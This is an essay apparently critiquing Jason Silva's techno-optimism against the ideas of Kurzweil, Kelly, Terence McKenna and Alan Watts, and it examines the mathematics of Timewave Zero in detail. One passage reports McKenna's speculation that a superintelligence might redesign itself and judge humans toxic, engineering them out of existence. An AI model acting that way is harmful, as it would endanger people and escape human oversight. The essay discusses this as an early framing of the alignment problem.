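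Protein folding is a case where both men are partly right. *Thinkism* quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours and has tiny machines built from proteins within days. AI has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised both this work and computational protein design. Mindplex raises the question of whether a scaled-up model could solve problems such as ageing. The protein model learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years, but nobody has a comparable collection of data on what makes people live longer.

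Chinen (2026), in a personal blog post, reaches a similar conclusion about drugs. To design an anti-ageing drug with little laboratory work, an AI would need to know how the molecule affects every other part of the body, which is far beyond present knowledge. Replacing worn-out organs would take less understanding, but surgeons would still have to test the replacements in patients. AI may well shorten this work by years. Kelly's argument rules out only a sudden cure for ageing.

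### Silva's version

Silva has called the singularity "an epic metaphor". As a metaphor for people outgrowing their limits, it needs no date or evidence, but he also makes literal predictions. "We're going to cure ageing!" he told the New Statesman, citing a company Google had just started for the purpose (Calico, founded in September 2013).

His reason is that biology is becoming software. He told the same magazine that gene sequencing was improving three times faster than Moore's law, and the cost of reading a human genome did fall from about $100 million in 2001 to a few thousand dollars by 2015. But cheaper sequencing doesn't make it safe to rewrite genes. Kelly's objection applies here again, because doctors can't test a change on a patient a thousand times in an afternoon, or undo it if it fails, as programmers can with software.

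When Dare asked what would have changed by 2025, Silva predicted "software patches" for illnesses, genes and even ageing. He was probably speaking in late 2013 or 2014, about eleven years ahead of that date, since he says in the interview that he left Miami in 2005, then spent five years in Los Angeles and three and a half in New York, and he talks about Calico as new.

Silva was partly right about illness. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his particular mutation. This is close to what Silva meant by a patch, though no such patch existed for ageing.

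In 2018 Silva expressed doubts about uploading a mind without a body, as Kurzweil had in 2001. Kurzweil wrote that anyone who moves a mind to a computer had "better provide a body", because a mind without one would soon become depressed.

Kurzweil raised a harder problem that Silva does not take up. He imagines a machine that scans his brain while he sleeps and creates a perfect copy of him. The copy would believe that it is Kurzweil, but the original would still be in bed and would not accept that he can now be killed without loss. Kurzweil then imagines replacing his brain a little at a time, and notices that this also ends with a new Kurzweil and the old one gone. He leaves open whether the new Kurzweil is the same person. The question matters to someone who wants to escape death, because the original would still die even if a copy lived forever.

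### The dangers Silva leaves out

"Technology has always been a double-edged sword," Silva told the New Statesman. Kurzweil had used almost the same words in 2001, but he went on to describe the dangers. He warned that an ordinary college laboratory would soon be able to make germs more dangerous than nuclear weapons, that tiny self-copying robots could multiply out of control, and that a government could hide such robots in drinking water to influence people's thoughts. He devotes chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near* to the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (which he takes to include AI).

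Kurzweil opposes banning whole fields of research because he thinks a ban would drive the work underground, but he does want engineers to agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the wild. He thinks any machine that does copy itself should have to fetch its instructions from a secure central computer.

Both Kurzweil and Kelly discuss Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Kurzweil accepts Kaczynski's claim that people cannot separate the good parts of technology from the bad. Kelly agrees with Kaczynski that technology has become a self-sustaining system, but denies that it destroys freedom, arguing that it gives people more ways to live. Kelly also studies the Amish, who try a new device and watch how it affects their families and communities before deciding whether to keep it. He admires this method but notes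 that the Amish depend on the outside world for things they choose not to make themselves.

Silva practices this discipline in a small way himself. He told Costello that he turns off his phone to watch a film or read a book. He is far less cautious about technology's effect on society as a whole. When the New Statesman's interviewer said that the internet had become a surveillance tool and that economic growth was driving climate change, Silva replied that the world had never been less violent, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker. Even if this is true, a decline in violence does not show that governments spy on people less.

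Silva expects abundance to eliminate the problem of outdated job skills. He told the New Statesman that new technologies reach the poor as mobile phones did, that desalination will provide more water than people need, and that people will leave capitalism behind. Phones did become cheap, but not every technology does. In 2023 the makers of Casgevy, the first treatment approved in the United States that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, priced it at $2.2 million per patient.

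Silva also replies that earlier generations panicked over writing, the telegraph and television, and that present troubles are growing pains. This is a fair answer to people who fear a technology only because it is new. It works less well against a danger without precedent, because historical averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. If a technology had a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe in each decade, the chance of avoiding one for eight decades would still be about 92 per cent. People therefore could not tell from eighty years of improvement whether the technology was safe.

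Kurzweil at least explains how people might survive new dangers. He notes that people built defences against computer viruses as the viruses appeared, and he expects them to try harder against anything deadly. But programmers learned from attacks that did limited damage, and people may not get the chance to learn from a first engineered plague. The same problem affects Kelly's small surplus, which compounds only if no single loss wipes out what people have built up. In his 2026 talks, Silva does ask that wisdom keep pace with power, but in his earlier answers he treats people's survival of past dangers as a reason to expect them to survive new ones.

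## Terence McKenna and Alan Watts: ecstasy, novelty and the self

Terence McKenna (1946–2000), an American writer and lecturer, also expected change to speed up until it reached a climax on 21 December 2012. He based this forecast on a drug experience and an ancient Chinese oracle. Silva took his stage manner from McKenna, along with the belief that drugs and computers serve similar purposes. Alan Watts (1915–1973), an English-born interpreter of Zen, taught that people suffer because they mistake themselves for separate beings.

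### Novelty theory and Timewave Zero

Novelty theory is McKenna's claim that the universe produces ever more complexity and connection, ever faster, towards an end point. In a lecture from the late 1990s, he gave the human body, society and the living planet as examples of novelty, and said that each level becomes "the platform for further advance". Novelty can still fall for a time. According to Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?*, McKenna thought that a creative force and a conservative one compete throughout history.

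The mathematical version, Timewave Zero, began in 1971, when McKenna and his brother Dennis took psilocybin mushrooms at La Chorrera in the Colombian Amazon. McKenna believed that a higher intelligence had told him to look for a map of time in the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination. The book contains 64 figures called hexagrams, each a stack of six broken or unbroken lines.

McKenna took the hexagrams in their traditional order and counted how many lines change from each one to the next. The first hexagram has six unbroken lines and the second has six broken ones, so his first number is 6. He plotted all 64 numbers as a jagged line and paired it with a copy running backwards. He then laid this pair over two versions of itself, stretched to three and six times its size. He compared the lines at 384 positions (6 × 64) and turned the resulting numbers into a graph of history. The graph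 falls as novelty rises and reaches zero when novelty becomes infinite.

The same pattern recurs in cycles, each 64 times shorter than the last:

64 × 384 days = 24,576 days, or about 67.29 years

384 days ÷ 64 = 6 days

6 days ÷ 64 = 2.25 hours

All the cycles end at the same moment. McKenna liked these lengths because 384 days is close to 13 lunar months and 67 years is close to six sunspot cycles.

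None of this arithmetic produces a date. The mathematician Watkins (2010) reports that McKenna slid the finished graph along the timeline until it seemed to match history best. In one version of the story, McKenna started from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, added 67.29 years, and got mid-November 2012. He later moved the end date to 21 December, when a long cycle of the Maya calendar finishes. At other times, he said he had found the December date before he knew about the Maya.

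### The half twist

Matthew Watkins admired McKenna's other work and wrote to him offering mathematical help. They met in early 1996 at Palenque, a Maya site in Mexico, where Watkins explained what he had found in the manual for McKenna's software. Watkins, in *Autopsy for a Mathematical Hallucination?*, condenses the whole construction into one formula. In outline, each of the 384 numbers is

w = |a₁ + 3a₂ + 6a₃| + |g₁ + 3g₂ + 6g₃|

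where a is the difference in slope between a forward line and its backward partner, g is a measure of the gap between them, and the subscripts refer to the three sizes of line.

Watkins objected to a step that McKenna had never mentioned in print. The step reverses the sign of three slope terms, a₁ every 32 positions, a₂ every 96 and a₃ every 192. At position 200, it reverses only a₃. If the three slope differences there were 2, 1 and 1, the first half of the formula would give 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 without the reversal and 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, which counts as 1, with it. That point in history would become far more novel for no reason that anyone could give. Peter Meyer, who wrote the software, called the step "the mysterious 'half twist'" and admitted in a footnote that he did not understand it.

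McKenna told Watkins he could not remember why he had included it, then suggested that it preserved a geometric property of the original drawing. Watkins showed that it does the opposite, because the sign depends on a point's position in the sequence, not the shape of the lines there. By the end of the week McKenna had conceded that the theory seemed to have "no basis in rational thought". He let Watkins publish the critique on his website, but he did not give up the theory and went on to promote a revised wave by the physicist John Sheliak.

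In *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal*, Meyer replies that anyone can leave out the half twist. This gives a slightly different set of 384 numbers and a similar wave, which might fit history at least as well as the old one. Watkins had already shown McKenna the wave without the twist, and reports that McKenna agreed it did not match the course of novelty.

Meyer is right that the error does not rule out every timewave. But he also grants that nobody has defined novelty well enough to assign values to historical events, which is a worse problem. Davis (2000), in *Terence McKenna's Last Trip*, lists the Black Death, the Enlightenment and the birth of Muhammad among the peaks. Someone who is free to choose the events, and has already moved the graph to suit them, can make many different curves fit well. Watkins adds that the cycles are multiples of the Earth's day, although McKenna applied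 them to the history of a universe billions of years older than the Earth.

The end date at least made McKenna's theory testable. He had predicted an event of infinite novelty, beyond which nobody could describe anything, but no such event had occurred by 22 December 2012, twelve years after his death. When Watkins challenged him over his change of mind, McKenna answered that the idea was worth spreading even if it was false, because people who expected a transformation would help bring it about. Silva defends his films similarly, saying that he designs them to induce a state.

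### McKenna's curve and Kurzweil's

McKenna's idea that each advance is a platform for the next closely resembles the feedback in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Both men also describe a history that runs from matter through life and culture to a transformation in the twenty-first century. Silva understandably hears them as saying the same thing.

Kurzweil's exponential curve has a finite value on every date, so the growth it describes could continue after 2045. McKenna's cycles, however, shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into the last 384 days, and his graph cannot continue past its end.

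The bigger difference is in the evidence. Other people can check Kurzweil's figures for the price of computing, and his chart would show it if computers stopped getting cheaper. McKenna had no unit of novelty and no series of measurements. Kurzweil loses this advantage when he writes about progress as a whole, and there his argument is much closer to McKenna's.

### McKenna on intelligent machines

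McKenna was more frightened of AI than Silva's use of him suggests. In the same lecture he said he could feel an AI growing, with the planet as its embryo and the human community as its placenta. He expected a superintelligence to start redesigning itself within five seconds of coming into existence, and he had "no notion of how it will see us". He hoped it would behave like a bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure who works for the release of all beings, and said people would be "thoroughly hung out to dry" if it did not.

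Elsewhere McKenna asked whether the new intelligence was "god or demon", and answered that only the intelligence could know. In a passage quoted in The Sociable's *Terence McKenna’s cyberdelic evolution of consciousness as it relates to AI* (2017), he wonders whether such a machine would judge people toxic and inefficient and engineer them out of existence, or whether its makers could give it "a sense of filial piety", the respect that children owe their parents. This is an early, informal statement of what researchers now call the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving a powerful AI aims that are good for people.

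His reasons were less impressive than his question. He compared a 1,000-megahertz processor with a brain running at about 100 hertz and concluded that the machine was a million times faster. The ratio is actually ten million, and it is a poor measure of thinking because a brain has billions of cells working at once. McKenna also expected intelligence to emerge unplanned from the complexity of the internet. Companies instead built language models deliberately, although they trained them on text people had put online. He was right that designers would only dimly understand how their machines worked.

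McKenna wanted people to change themselves in order to keep up. He told Davis that they would need to augment themselves "chemically, mechanically, or otherwise", and he thought of psychedelics as catalysts that would help programmers understand what they were building. In *Future of Art*, McKenna (1998) also imagined people moving their consciousness into machines and merging with a planetary mind.

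Despite such hopes, McKenna had little interest in living forever. His biographer Graham St John describes this ambivalence in *Zone Ghost in the Machine* (Institute of Network Cultures, 2025). McKenna called the internet an "intimation of immortality", but he mocked people who planned to freeze their heads, and said that the Tao, the natural way of things in Chinese thought, flows through life and nonlife "with equal ease". A few months before he died of brain cancer, he told an interviewer he was less afraid of death than he had expected to be.

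McKenna still accepted radiation, surgery and an experimental gene therapy, in which doctors soaked the cavity left by the tumour with an engineered virus. He wanted to live longer but could also accept that he would die, an acceptance missing from Silva, who treats death as an abomination.

### Silva's psychedelic dream

Silva learned a way of performing from McKenna. He told Dare that McKenna and Leary would "wax rhapsodic" on stage without a script, and compared them with freestyle rappers. He also said they were only rehashing what they had written in their books. For most of his career Silva had published no such books, so his audiences could not look up the longer argument.

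Silva also took from McKenna a link between drugs and technology. In *Food of the Gods* (1992), McKenna proposed that psychedelic mushrooms had helped early humans to develop language. In a note that Dangerous Minds published with his video, Silva describes language as the first information technology, a way to send thoughts through the air as patterns of sound. If both ideas are right, a drug helped to produce the first technology, and mushrooms and computers belong to the same history of the expanding mind. Silva called McKenna's proposal "a wild hypothesis", but he treats the history that depends on it as settled. No direct evidence shows that early humans ate the mushrooms.

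Writers call this combination of psychedelic culture and computing "cyberdelic", on the view that both extend the mind. McKenna made the connection early. In "Post Electric Thought", an unpublished 1970 manuscript that he later disowned, he imagined a worldwide electronic community with all human knowledge available on demand. In the 1990s he predicted that people would live simply on a restored Earth and close their eyes to see "menus hanging in space". Silva similarly told the New Statesman that people will enter "universes of our own construction".

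In the same interview, Silva says that technology has become "the literalisation of the psychedelic dream of mind expansion". He argues that "psychedelic" means manifesting the mind, that the dream was to overcome the limits of mind, distance and space, and that phones and networks now do so. They have overcome distance, but a phone lets someone reach more people while leaving their ordinary consciousness much as it was, and psychedelic users valued the drugs for changing that consciousness. Silva's sentence is persuasive only because "mind expansion" can mean either extending a person's reach or changing their consciousness.

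Silva was describing that change second-hand. Around the end of 2013, he told the New Statesman that he was fond of marijuana and alcohol but had never taken "the strong psychedelics". He recommended taking such drugs in controlled surroundings and compared them to an aeroplane, which only a trained pilot should fly. McKenna advised people to eat five grams of mushrooms and lie down in silence and darkness.

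Silva's caution is sensible, but his reason for it undermines McKenna's view. Silva said that, from what he gathered, "set and setting" (a person's state of mind and surroundings) determine 99 per cent of a psychedelic experience. McKenna believed that the drugs reveal laws that govern the world, and told Davis that "there is no deeper truth". If the experience mostly reflects people's expectations, a visitor to the Amazon from the Californian counterculture, where the *I Ching* was popular, might well hear a voice recommending it.

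Marijuana, the drug Silva did know, raises the same doubt. In his Big Think essay, he quotes Norman Mailer's praise of it for "getting new connections in the brain". Silva also composes by making connections, moving from one quotation to another. A drug can make a connection feel important whether or not it is true, so someone still has to check it when sober, as Watkins did for McKenna.

### Watts and the separate self

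In *The Book: On the Taboo Against Knowing Who You Are* (1966), Watts argues that the separate self is an illusion. Most people feel that they are a mind inside a bag of skin, with the world outside. Watts points out that nobody can describe what a body does without describing its surroundings, because walking needs ground, breathing needs air, and seeing needs light. He concludes that the organism and its environment are one process, and that each person is something the whole universe is doing, as a wave is something the ocean does. He says people learn to feel separate because their parents and teachers treat them as independent agents from infancy.

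The argument shows that people depend on the world for everything they do, but not quite that they are identical with it. A wave is an action of the ocean, yet a swimmer can still tell one wave from another, and each wave ends. Watts accepts this, and wants people to stop identifying only with their individual selves.

Watts gives practical advice in an earlier book, *The Wisdom of Insecurity* (1951). Everything alive changes, so anyone who demands permanence is at odds with life. Watts thinks the craving for security is itself the feeling of insecurity, and that it grows as people try to satisfy it, just as holding one's breath leaves one short of air. He advises people to stop looking for protection and pay attention to what is happening. A frightened person who does this will find fear, but no separate self that needs protecting.

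Silva rarely names Watts in interviews, so a resemblance between their ideas is weak evidence that he borrowed from Watts. He could have absorbed the same ideas from McKenna, Leary or the circle around the *Whole Earth Catalog*, since Watts belonged to the same Californian counterculture and used cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to explain Zen.

The closest resemblance is a line from 2014, "we are it and it is us", from which Silva concludes that people can change the rules. He had similarly told the New Statesman that the division between nature and technology is false and that the "flimsy distinction between user and world" will disappear.

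Watts drew a lesson of acceptance from this premise, while Silva draws one of control. The premise doesn't favour either conclusion, because if everything people do is something the universe does, that includes both dying and looking for a cure for ageing. Being part of nature also doesn't give people power over its laws, just as a whirlpool is part of a river but cannot change how water flows. Doctors and engineers change what happens by learning those laws and using them.

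Silva is also inconsistent about the self. He speaks as though people and the universe were one when he talks about power, but when he talks about death he wants to preserve individual minds, or "salvage subjective worlds", as he told Dare. Watts would have compared these minds to waves in an ocean. Someone who really felt identical with the ocean would have less reason to fear the end of one wave, although they might still seek medical treatment, as McKenna did.

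### The psychedelic transhumanist

Silva now openly markets the combination of drugs and machines. His website advertises a keynote called "The Psychedelic Transhumanist", a history of mind expansion "from acid tests to algorithms" for what he calls daring audiences. His 2026 book, *The Ecstatic States of America: A Manifesto for a New Country of the Mind*, presents consciousness as a frontier and experience as the next territory to explore. McKenna had used the same image when he promised that anyone who took a large enough dose could be "a Magellan in his own mind".

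Nick Gillespie interviewed Silva about the book in August 2026 for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Gillespie describes the book as a fusion of AI and psychedelics that updates the optimism of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and the early *Wired*. They also discussed Silva's childhood in Venezuela as Hugo Chávez came to power, and his love of the freedom that America offers at its best. The word "States" in the title is therefore partly political, which is new in Silva's work.

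Silva has also put the combination into practice by talking with an AI simulation of McKenna on his YouTube channel, the first in a series that also includes Aristotle, Leary and Steve Jobs. The simulation described itself as "a kind of McKennaoid". In an essay for the Institute of Network Cultures, St John, who has questioned similar programs himself, asks how far they reflect the person asking, and notices that they reproduce McKenna's utopian talk without his paradoxes and levity. That question is relevant to Silva because he already looks to other thinkers for agreement. McKenna's own work includes the demon and the threat of extinction as well as the ecstasy.

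In his talks on AI, Silva is more careful than he was in 2013. He says machines make answers abundant, which leaves people the work of imagining and asking better questions, and he advises them to use AI as "a cognitive partner, not a replacement self". In another keynote, "The Power of Gods", whose motto is "Exponential power requires exponential wisdom", he asks whether human maturity can keep pace with innovation, which he assumes will continue.

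Silva's motto is a considerable concession to his critics, but exponential wisdom would not be enough. Suppose that power doubles every year and wisdom every two years. Both grow exponentially, but after ten years power has grown 1,024-fold and wisdom only 32-fold, so power per unit of wisdom has grown 32-fold. To keep up, wisdom would have to double as fast as power, and nobody knows how to measure or double it. The remedies Silva advertises are changes of attitude, such as meeting acceleration "with agency instead of dread". These may help an anxious audience, but they offer no guidance to governments or AI companies on what to do.

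Erik Davis started from the same place but has come to a much darker view. He wrote the *Wired* profile of McKenna and the book *TechGnosis*. He mentions in Techgnosis that Silva once came to his living room to record a *Shots of Awe* conversation about that book. On 21 September 2026, Davis published a newsletter post, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei took the phrase from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, and his essay described how AI could transform medicine, science and work for the better. Davis writes that he cannot imagine those benefits outweighing the harms now becoming apparent.

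Davis's reasons apply to Silva, though Silva is not his subject. He argues first that if AI makes cancer research ten or a hundred times better, it will do the same for scams, surveillance and weapons. This doesn't settle whether the harms would outweigh the benefits, because multiplying both by the same number leaves the larger one larger. If the benefits were worth 3 and the harms 2, a hundredfold increase would turn a surplus of 1 into a surplus of 100. Davis would have to show that the harms will grow faster than the benefits, or that people cannot recover from them.

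Davis's stronger argument is that extreme acceleration, even of good things, could destroy people's shared sense of reality and perhaps their sanity. Silva asks people to grow wiser as fast as their machines grow more powerful. But people usually become wiser by living with the results of their actions and talking them over with others who saw the same things. If Davis is right, acceleration will leave them less time for this and less agreement about what happened.
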